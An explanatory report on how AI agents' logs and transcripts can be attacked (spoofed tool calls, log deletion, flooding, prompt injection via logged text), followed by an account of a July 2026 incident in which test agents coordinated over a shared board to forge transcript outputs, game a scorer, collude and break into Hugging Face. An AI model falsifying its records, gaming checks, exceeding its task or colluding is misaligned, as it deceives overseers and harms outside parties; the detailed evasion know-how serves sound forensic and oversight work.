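# Attacks on the logs and traces of AI agents

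## What an agent run records, and how the record can be attacked

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web interface. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next. Every run leaves records. Some resemble the timestamped lists of events that computer systems have logged for decades. The transcript, which is newer, is a step-by-step record of one agent's messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, if the operator keeps it, reasoning. When an agent deletes data or leaks a file, these records are most of the evidence investigators have. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers already use them to find the step at which a run failed, and that regulation increasingly requires companies to keep them.

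Human intruders have long deleted logs to hide what they did. With AI agents, the software that carries out the actions usually also logs them, and the agent often works on the machines that store the log. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the systems under suspicion produce the record. Agents also generate more text than people can follow, so companies use AI reviewers, which are models that classify, summarise or investigate logs, and text inside a log can steer these models.

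### One run and its records

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop complains that the checkout page charges the wrong delivery fee, and an employee passes the complaint to a system of three agents. The planner, which runs in a software vendor's cloud, reads the complaint and the shop's recent error logs and writes a plan. The coder, on a build machine, changes the program and tests it. The deployer, on the shop's live server, installs the new version and updates the database. The next morning, a table of customer addresses is missing from the database. The shop wants to know which agent deleted it, on whose instruction, and why.

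Each agent has a harness, the program that sends text to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns their outputs. The harness writes several of the records below. Others come from telemetry, the data that running software emits about its own activity.

| Record | What it holds here | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | One agent's messages, tool calls, outputs, perhaps reasoning | The harness | The harness and its administrators; the agent too, if its tools reach the file | Developers, automated graders, AI reviewers, investigators |
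| Tool-call log | Name, inputs, output and time of each tool call | The harness, or the server that provides the tool | Administrators of whichever program writes it | Security staff, auditors |
| Trace | Linked entries that follow the job from planner to coder to deployer | Each harness and service sends its part to a collector | Administrators of the collector; any sender can add entries | Engineers, investigators |
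| Operating-system log | Log-ins, programs started, files opened on one machine | The operating system | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, an agent included | The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks |
| Network log | Connections between machines | Firewalls and similar devices | Network administrators; agents with overly broad rights | The SOC |
| Website log | Requests to the checkout page, with text that customers typed | The shop's website | The site's administrators; any visitor can add entries | Engineers, the planner, AI reviewers |
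| Agents' own files | The plan, the coder's notes and test report, the release note | The agents | The agents and anyone else with access to the folder | The other agents, employees |

The same program, the harness, writes the transcript and much of the tool-call log and trace. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks by having a language model read each one's source code and cite the file and line behind its verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. They found no framework that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, which the running system writes itself, and the other thirteen did not keep even that.

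The operating system and the firewall write their logs separately from the agents, which makes those logs valuable to the shop. But they record only system events. The live server's log can show that the deployer's process connected to the database at a certain minute, but not that a sentence in the planner's plan led to the deletion. Sardianos and colleagues point out that agents influence one another through ordinary language, which leaves no link that an operating system can observe.

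An accurate log may also leave out too much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In another of its examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent evaded the policy. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, an article for incident responders, reports that many deployments log only high-level status events and that relevant data often expires within seven to thirty days. At the shop, an entry reading only "database update completed" would be true but of little use.

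Whether tampering misleads an investigator also depends on which copy of the record they hold. The authoritative record is the copy that graders, monitors or investigators rely on, as distinct from copies the agents can reach. If the harness immediately sends each entry to a server that the agents cannot contact, a coding agent that edits the transcript in its own working folder leaves the authoritative record on the server unchanged.

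### Four stages in the life of an entry

A log entry passes through four stages between an action and the conclusion someone draws from it. At capture, software observes the action and turns it into an entry. This happens at the capture point, which may be in the harness, in the operating system or between the agent and its tools. In storage, the entry stays until someone needs it or its retention period ends. At selection, a search, an alert rule or a sampling program picks out the few entries to be read. At reading, a person or an AI reviewer interprets them.

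An attack at capture makes the record false from the start. Dai and colleagues distinguish omitting something that happened, rewriting it, and fabricating something that never happened. For example, the deployer's transcript might show a routine backup with normal-looking output at the moment the server deletes the address table. This is a spoofed tool call, one whose recorded command or output differs from what ran or what came back. Protection added after capture doesn't help, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain, which links entries so that later changes can be detected, to the coding harness aider. They then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

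An investigator who finds a step missing from the deployer's transcript cannot conclude from the gap alone that anyone removed it, because the software running the agent may not have recorded it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, and every resulting record looked complete.

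In storage, the attacker alters or deletes an entry that was true when the software wrote it. The shop's deployer has administrator rights on the live server and could remove the lines that cover the minute of the deletion. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a malicious insider asks a security-patching agent to clean up the firewall logs as well, and the agent does so because its overly broad permissions allow it. Six agencies from five countries wrote this guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to require human approval before any log entries are deleted.

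How easily a later change can be detected depends on how the operator stores the record. Nian and colleagues rank storage on four levels: entries that anyone with access can edit without detection; append-only logs, which accept additions but no deletions or reordering; hash-chained logs; and signed logs, which a third party can verify without relying on the original system. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

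Flooding attacks selection by surrounding true, intact entries with too many others. Suppose the deployer repeats a harmless status check forty thousand times in the hour around the deletion. The deletion is still in the log, but the shop's AI reviewer can read only a limited amount of text, so a program passes it a sample, and the sample consists of status checks. No integrity test would raise an alarm. Agent logs are prone to this problem even without an attacker. The Australian guidance describes them as large, often repetitive and loosely structured, so an investigator may struggle to tell a deliberate flood from one produced by a clumsy agent.

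The attack on the reading step is prompt injection, which depends on how language models take in text. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents or tool outputs the software has added as one sequence. Developers can mark off the parts and train the model to give them different weight, but the model processes them together, and a sentence in a document can influence it as an instruction would. An attacker therefore needs access only to something the model will read, not to the model itself. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Labelling outside text as untrusted is at best a partial remedy. Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that text labelled this way still measurably influences agents.

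A log is also a document of this kind, and many of its fields hold text from strangers. A visitor to the shop might type into the delivery-notes box that the address table was due to be removed during planned maintenance. The website logs the note accurately. When an AI reviewer later searches the logs for the cause of the loss, it reads the note and reports a planned deletion. In this example the reviewer takes the planted text as fact, but it could also follow planted text as an instruction, for instance to leave certain entries out of a summary.

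Careful reading does not make up for damage done to a record at earlier stages. Dai and colleagues took 115 records, changed one place in a copy of each, and asked readers whether each version had been altered. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human annotators, judging by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. These figures apply to skilled tampering, because the researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered ones more often than chance.

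### Who attacks, and with what access

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only cause the system to write entries. A visitor to the shop's website can do this without a password, because every page request, failed log-in or complaint creates a log entry. The visitor can flood the log with entries or attempt prompt injection through the text they contain. The visitor cannot delete a line or make the harness misreport a command, and the entries accurately record what the visitor sent.

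A compromised agent is one that an outsider steers, for instance through planted instructions. The outsider needs a way to get text into the agent's input, such as the complaint that the planner reads, and can then do only what the agent's permissions allow. *When the AI lies to its own logs* warns that if those permissions cover the logs, planted instructions can make the agent suppress, redact or falsify entries.

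A scheming agent pursues its own aims while hiding this from the people overseeing it. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for such behaviour, gives its annotators a narrower definition, in which the agent pursues a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberately hides the scheming, for example by calling it a security improvement when it gives itself a new approval role. Scheming can happen without an outsider or planted text, so filtering the inputs does not protect against it. A scheming agent needs the same access as a compromised one to change the harness's record, but it can write a misleading plan, test report or release note without any access to the logs.

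Sardianos and colleagues classify attackers differently. Their external attacker works through untrusted content and never touches the infrastructure, a category that covers both the outsider who plants text and the agent that acts on it. Their "anticipating agent" acts knowing that someone will later reconstruct the run, whether its aims are its own or an intruder's. They add a "colluding recorder", which controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or fabricate entries. This last category is defined more by what the attacker controls than by its motive, so it would include both a deployer that took over the shop's log collector and a dishonest supplier of the harness.

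An agent may also tamper with its record just to get a passing score, without meaning to deceive people. Developers train and test agents with automated scorers, and falsifying the record can be the easiest way to pass. The shop's coder, unable to make a test succeed, might write "all tests passed" in a report that goes only to a grading program. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined cases from July 2026 in which OpenAI's test agents tampered with their own transcripts. In those cases, the agents' stated reasons always concerned the automated scorer, never people. An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, and a false record misleads an investigator who relies on it whether or not the agent meant to deceive people.

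### Why several agents make it harder

For convenience, the shop has given the coder and the deployer the same database key, so the database log attributes the deletion to one account and cannot show which of the two used it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if organisations share keys across agents or leave them unchanged, a thief can act under a trusted identity and leave audit logs that look legitimate. Names inside messages are even weaker evidence. Losey notes in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that a displayed name does not prove who posted a message.

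One agent's output is also the next agent's input. If the customer's complaint contains planted instructions, the planner may turn them into a step of its plan. The coder receives that step as a request from the planner, and the deployer receives a finished database script from the coder. By then nothing marks the text as coming from an outsider, and the deployer's transcript alone shows an agent that did what another agent asked. Nian and colleagues describe a matching gap in the log, which records agent B's call to an outside service but omits that agent A started the task. An auditor can therefore identify which agent made the call but cannot recover the chain of responsibility.

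Agents can even divide an act so that none of them is decisive, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. The ordinary test of cause asks whether the harm would have happened without the suspect. Suppose the shop ran two identical deployers, each of which would have deleted the table had the other not done so. Take away either one and the table is still gone, so by this test neither caused the loss. Sardianos and colleagues propose to replay the run with agents suppressed and to calculate

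ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

where v(A) is the drop in the probability of harm when the replay suppresses the whole set of agents A, and v({a}) is the drop when it suppresses agent a alone. For the two deployers v(A) is 1 and each single drop is 0, so ρ is 1 and the harm belongs to the combination. In the original chain, if stopping the planner, the coder or the deployer would each have saved the table, ρ is (1 − 3)/1, or −2. The method needs a sound recording to replay, and an attack on the record can deprive investigators of one.

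The pieces of that recording are on different machines and belong to different companies. The vendor holds the planner's transcript, the coder's is on the build machine, and the deployer's is on the live server, each with its own clock and retention period. Losey's list of places to look includes the model environment, the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents), cloud infrastructure, package systems, third-party platforms and the defenders' own tools. An attacker may need to damage only one piece, because without the coder's transcript investigators may be unable to link the other two, even if both are intact. Records held separately can also be compared, and Sardianos and colleagues argue that a colluding recorder becomes detectable only through inconsistencies between organisations. This comparison requires the organisations to have kept their parts. *When Only the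 Final Text Survives* (2026) covers the case where the exchanges between agents went partly unobserved and the visible output is a single text. At the shop, that text would be a release note stating that the delivery fee is now correct.

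## OpenAI's test agents tamper with their own transcripts, July 2026

ExploitGym is a collection of 898 test tasks that measure how well an AI agent can break into software. In each task, the agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use only that weakness to retrieve a flag, a piece of hidden data that proves the break-in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way because the weakness does not lead to the flag, which they did not intend. In its technical report on the events of July 2026, OpenAI counts 198 tasks that no model has ever solved.

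OpenAI began a large round of these tests on 7 July, with tens of thousands of agents and budgets that let many of them run for days. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents installed software packages through a shared internal server. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave short messages there. It asked for help, and other agents replied. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over what had become a shared message board. These counts come from Wijk and colleagues, two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board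 were among the 198 that no model had solved.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on the test, which also included tampering with transcripts. The agents were trying to learn more about the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer, although the investigators had no time to check the tags closely.

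### Why the agents wanted different transcripts

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed the method against a flag it had extracted from its own target. From then on, an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag, because OpenAI's scorer, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, did not check how an agent had obtained the flag.

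Under their instructions, the agents would fail if they used any route other than the specified weakness. They had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded that an AI model would read each transcript, find the first place where the flag appeared, and judge whether the agent had obtained it properly. They did not know that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Their work on falsifying transcripts, which was meant to defeat it, probably ruined several agents' runs.

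If the agents had been right, just seeing the calculated flag would have ruined an agent's chances. They called an agent that had seen its flag "poisoned", and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. A poisoned agent had to make the transcript show a proper break-in and remove the earlier entry that revealed it had seen the flag.

The agent that did most to organise this work was itself poisoned. It joined the board on the morning of 9 July with a much larger remaining budget than the agent that had started it. It took over that agent's notes and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some assignments were to replace the target program with an easier version, and others were aimed at the scoring process. Tampering with the transcript could make a break-in look proper, but it would help a poisoned agent only if someone also found a way to change existing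 entries.

The agents left their reasoning alone, even though it was in the transcripts and a model checking it for cheating would have found them explicitly planning the fraud. Wijk and colleagues searched for evidence that agents considered falsifying their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They are not sure why the agents didn't consider it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, and the agents may have learned from this that scorers don't check it.

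### From added text to substituted commands

Work on tool calls began on the morning of 9 July, and by early afternoon it accounted for 9 of the coordinator's first 31 assignments. At about 17:00 UTC an agent announced that it had put forged text at the start of a tool call's output, and it posted a package that let others do the same. At least three agents seem to have spoofed a tool call earlier that day, but their methods did not spread, perhaps because the agents had not packaged them for others. By the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered outputs in their own transcripts. The method's obvious drawback was that the real output still followed the forged text.

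These experiments put the agents' own runs at risk. One early experimenter's transcript ends about 22 seconds after its first success, probably because the agent had crashed the system it was running on. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours, and another agent posted a warning to the board to abandon the experiment the volunteers had been trying. Wijk and colleagues did not have a chance to confirm that the experiment had caused the agents to stop. Agents with little budget left, or with a poisoned transcript, took part in several kinds of risky tests for the benefit of the rest, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to.

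At around 02:00 on 11 July, an agent found a way to suppress the real output, so that only the forged text reached the transcript. At about 08:30, another agent made the transcript record one command while the machine ran a different one. It published its method an hour later, and at nearly the same time a further agent achieved a similar result by a different method. Altogether, at least a dozen agents helped develop the techniques, and nearly a hundred repeated them.

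The agents may never have used the methods for their original purpose. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs. If so, these agents probably had no chance to submit an answer. Others kept testing the methods until the end of that day, but by 13 July this testing had dwindled, along with most of the board's activity.

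The board had no way to check names, so one agent could post as another. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents began to attach cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let a reader verify that the holder of a particular key had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

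### How much tampering there was

The main figures all depend on AI models that read the transcripts and messages, because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

| Finding | How Wijk and colleagues obtained it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts | A model searched all the transcripts for such interest | Probably too low. The model applied a narrow test, and earlier, looser searches that also counted some other tampering with the scorer gave about 50% |
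| At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contain spoofed tool calls | A follow-up analysis of the same search | Probably too low. It missed several cases, including spoofing by the agent that started the board |
| More than 15% of the coordinator's assignments concerned transcripts | The investigators grouped its assignments into six broad categories | Uncertain. On the board as a whole, the model could not reliably tell work on transcripts from work on the scorer |

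The first two figures come from the 1,300 transcripts, nearly all of which belong to agents that had used the message board, where the spoofing packages were available. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the proportion across the whole ExploitGym evaluation may well be much lower. The third figure describes the priorities of one agent, the coordinator, which was more interested in transcripts than the board's users as a whole were. It did have a good deal of influence on the board, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

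Counting transcripts also doesn't measure how much of each one is false. All the spoofing that Wijk and colleagues found consisted of small tests that the agents had made no effort to disguise. The researchers found no transcript in which an agent had falsified a long series of tool calls or used spoofing to pass its task.

### An accurate log of something that did not happen

In one of these tests, an agent issued a command that should have printed a word and then paused. The transcript shows a different word and no pause, and the real command never ran. In a second test, the recorded command should have created a file and printed a line of text. The transcript shows a line of text, but the file did not exist afterwards.

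In both cases the logger worked correctly. It stored the command the agent had issued and the reply that came back, and nobody edited either of them later. But the reply was already false when the logger received it, because the agents had learned to take control of the part of the system that carries out commands and returns their results.

This attack happens at capture, so a hash chain or a copy on a server the agents couldn't reach would only have preserved the forged reply. To expose the forgery, an investigator would need a second observation of the same event, such as the missing file, or a record made at a capture point the agent did not control.

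The agents could not hide everything this way. An agent had to set up the spoof with actions that were visible in its transcript, and any output it read using the spoof also appeared there. The transcript also included the agent's reasoning, and in the first test the agent noted with excitement, directly after the false output, that the spoof had worked. A reader with the whole transcript could therefore find the point where the tool calls stopped being reliable, but a reader with only the tool-call log, or a sample of entries from after that point, would have had much less evidence of the spoof.

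Some agent may have spoofed its transcript more subtly and escaped notice. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because they would expect to see cases in the wide gap between crude tests and tampering that removes all evidence of itself. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, although they did not search for them thoroughly. The argument is reasonable for agents that shared nearly every advance with one another, but it would not apply to an agent that kept its method to itself.

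### Why the old entries survived

Spoofing could falsify only what came next. For a poisoned agent this was not enough, because the calculated flag was already in its transcript.

Many agents tried to deal with this by editing or deleting logs inside their container, the closed-off environment in which each of them ran. This did not affect the transcripts that OpenAI kept, because a separate mechanism wrote those without using the container's files. Most of these agents understood this. One observed that the log it could edit was "Not source of truth", and another deleted its local files anyway in case it helped. A third considered writing a complete false log and leaving it where the scorer might collect it.

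OpenAI ran no model to read the transcripts, so the scorer the agents had in mind had no authoritative record. Wijk and colleagues guess that such a model would have used the real transcripts, not the local logs.

Container resets were a more promising route. Containers occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of the agent's transcript and the agent's memory of it. Some poisoned agents realized that a well-timed reset would give them a clean transcript. On 9 July a volunteer agent tried to cause a reset, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. Other agents then became more careful and studied the resets instead. They exchanged theories about the cause, made several wrong predictions, and eventually built a system that automatically reported resets to the board.

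Wijk and colleagues, whose investigation covered events up to 13 July, found no evidence that any agent had deliberately caused a reset or changed an earlier entry. The lack of evidence is less reassuring for resets, because a successful attempt would have erased its own traces from the transcript. Their conclusion rests mainly on the message board, which the resets did not affect and where the agents reported repeated failures. Weak circumstantial evidence suggests that tests of tool-call spoofing set off some of the resets, in which case the agents destroyed parts of the record by accident. Agents took over more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that they then succeeded in editing transcripts.

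### OpenAI's statement and its critics

In one short paragraph of its technical report, OpenAI writes that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that the evaluator would not recognise the cheating. It says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". On 26 August, the day the report was published, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had altered outputs in the actual transcripts OpenAI had given them. Public critics have concluded that OpenAI's statement is false.

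Both reports could be right. For example, OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the logger had stored it. The spoofed outputs would then not count as an effect on the logs, because the logs recorded them correctly. This reading agrees with everything Wijk and colleagues found, but it makes OpenAI's statement far less reassuring, because the statement would not cover the only kind of tampering known to have worked.

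OpenAI's graders and monitors may also use records other than these transcripts. This is plausible for the graders, because the scorer in this evaluation did not read transcripts. But for the statement to hold for the monitors, they would need a separate log of what the machines actually ran and returned. Neither report describes such a log, and Wijk and colleagues refer to the transcripts they received as the real ones.

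OpenAI may also have meant "observed" literally, if its own reviewers saw only the failed attempts. Spoofing was easy to miss. Wijk and colleagues discovered it only on their third visit, in mid-August, after an earlier search for deception had not found it. However, on 19 August they sent OpenAI a draft that included the results of that visit, and OpenAI commented on it the next day. OpenAI had a week to qualify or explain its statement.

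Finally, OpenAI may mean only that the tampering didn't change any grades or mislead any monitors. That would fit the small tests that Wijk and colleagues describe, but OpenAI's sentence is about the logs themselves, not the conclusions anyone drew from them.

The critics' conclusion follows if OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts that Wijk and colleagues did. They may well have, and it is then hard to see how a false output in the transcript could leave the log unaffected in any ordinary sense. But neither report establishes that they did, so calling OpenAI's statement "false" goes somewhat further than the evidence. OpenAI could settle the matter by showing what its monitors received for the tool calls in the 96 transcripts. Until it does, its statement is a poor basis for assuming that the monitors saw what the agents actually did.

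### Whom the agents meant to deceive

The two reports agree on motive. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues searched for deception on each of their three visits, the last time across all the transcripts they had. Whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering with its transcript, it cited the automated scorer. Agents very rarely reasoned about how to escape detection by people, and the clearest examples concerned outsiders. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Another chose a stolen account that looked well established to improve the chance that its request for access to a dataset would be approved. Agents thought far more often about OpenAI's and Hugging Face's automated security checks, and usually only about the check blocking their next step.

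The two findings are not independent, however, because both reports concern the same runs and OpenAI writes that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The training record supports the view that the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as the runs went on and that some of it had been rewarded. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. Training of this kind could lead an agent to falsify a transcript that it expects a scorer to read,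 even if it has no hidden plan.

But wanting a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chances in order to help others cheat. One agent with a very large remaining budget had doubts about ending its run early for an experiment that could benefit only other agents, but then agreed. Many agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the board, and none that tried. The agents knowingly pursued aims that nobody at OpenAI had given them, which is half of the definition of a scheming agent. There is very little evidence for the other half, which is hiding those aims from the people in charge. *SchemeArena*'s stricter definition also requires a long-term goal, and neither report identifies one.

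The agents reasoned openly about the fraud, which is evidence against a concealed plan. An agent trying to hide its aims from people would presumably not have described them in a transcript that people could read. But the incident is limited as evidence about scheming, because the agents were preparing for a machine reader that they believed ignored their reasoning, and they seldom thought about human readers. They might have acted differently if they had expected a person to investigate. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. Their searches also relied heavily on what agents wrote down, so they could have missed a deception that an agent never put into words.

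## How investigators reconstructed the OpenAI incident from partly unreliable records

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two sources, both supplied by OpenAI. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, that OpenAI took from the package server on 20 July. The second was the set of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly about how the company had assembled what it gave them.

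The board held far fewer messages than entries, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After reassembly, there were about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators recognised posts by a two-letter prefix that agents consistently added. The same part of the server held another 18.8 million entries without the prefix. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators concluded that these did not look like messages, although most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks.

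### How the selection widened

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full board late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to trace an intrusion, but it can miss an agent that spent its whole run tampering with its transcript and never touched Hugging Face.

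Wijk and colleagues used the board to measure what was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, found 15 about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 authors appeared in the transcripts, and a more thorough search by OpenAI raised this to six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By then the investigators had already written two versions of their report. They had proposed a broader dataset on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing one because a complete set would take much longer to assemble.

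OpenAI changed how it selected transcripts after the 30% result. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location on the server. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators discovered the spoofed tool calls on this visit, so a report published a week earlier would have presented the transcripts as a faithful account of what the agents ran.

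OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no originals to compare the transcripts with. OpenAI could, however, remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

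### Putting times on the actions

Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. Without these times, it would have been hard to tell which agent had invented a technique and which had copied it.

The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance from the date on a fresh reply from a website. They then spaced the entries between two such moments evenly. If entry i has the known time tᵢ and entry j the known time tⱼ, an entry k between them gets

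tₖ = tᵢ + (tⱼ − tᵢ) × (k − i) / (j − i)

If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 220, the formula gives 14:05 for entry 210. It assumes that every entry took equally long, so a single slow command can shift the estimates around it.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from the known times around it and comparing the two. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the hidden time usually had another close to it, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without known times. As a separate check, OpenAI retrieved the true times of 20 actions. Agents had seen ten of the times directly, and these were correct to within seconds. The other ten had been estimated and were correct to within a few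 minutes.

A forged tool output could also contain a false time. The investigators' program discarded times that contradicted the order of the transcript or fell outside its recorded start and end. This would catch a large shift but might miss a small one.

Errors of a few minutes don't affect the broad sequence of events, but they matter for claims about who came first. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate timestamps may be why some agents appear to have spoofed tool calls before the announcement that made the method popular. One search returned a case of tampering dated before the board existed. They suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was badly wrong, or the agent had not tampered at all.

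### What was missing

On the third visit, the investigators traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, found only the agent in six, and could not identify the author in one. (The rows of their detailed breakdown add up to 101, so one message probably appears twice.) They conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity there. The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%.

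This test can also help detect hidden posts, though the investigators do not mention this use. A post leaves an entry on the package server and a tool call in the transcript. If agents had used spoofing to hide their posts, the board would contain messages with no matching action in any transcript. Only two messages in the sample had no matching action and no explanation. That is some evidence against large-scale hidden posting, though it doesn't cover commands that left nothing on the board.

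The test also cannot find agents that never used the board, because the messages came from the board and OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for it. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including in other parts of the package server, on an outside file service and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the package server. Wijk and colleagues find this plausible but did not check it carefully.

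Part of the missing activity is explained by the container resets, which erased recent actions from transcripts but left posts on the board. One agent sent two of the sampled messages during a period erased this way. It later noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

The investigators estimate that resets removed the records of 3 to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board. They first calculated 7.5%, then lowered it for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so nobody outside can check the correction. The resets came in waves, and the two largest fell late on 10 July and early on 11 July, around when an agent first suppressed real tool output and another got into Hugging Face's servers. The share of records lost from those hours may be well above the average.

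Some transcripts also stop too soon. One agent's background program posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ends, which suggests the agent was still running. Missing endings are one reason Wijk and colleagues know little about what agents finally submitted to the scorer.

### Reading with a model that had taken part

At one million tokens per transcript, the set would have totaled 1.3 billion tokens, and many transcripts were several times longer. Three people could not read that much in six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model through software). OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment.

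Sol searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. It listed the relevant entries in each section and rated them from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports totalling well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked selected passages, so a person was unlikely to see anything these initial searches missed.

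Sol at first missed the spoofing entirely and later missed several cases of it. Wijk and colleagues think this was mainly because spoofing is complicated and often runs in background programs, which Sol had trouble following. Gaps in the transcripts may have hidden other cases. Sol also left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

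The investigators were also concerned about Sol's sympathies. Sol described the malicious change that an agent had labelled as temporary diagnostics, but did not make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

Sol was itself under investigation for its part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading about this might have made it more likely to collude again. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected one. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

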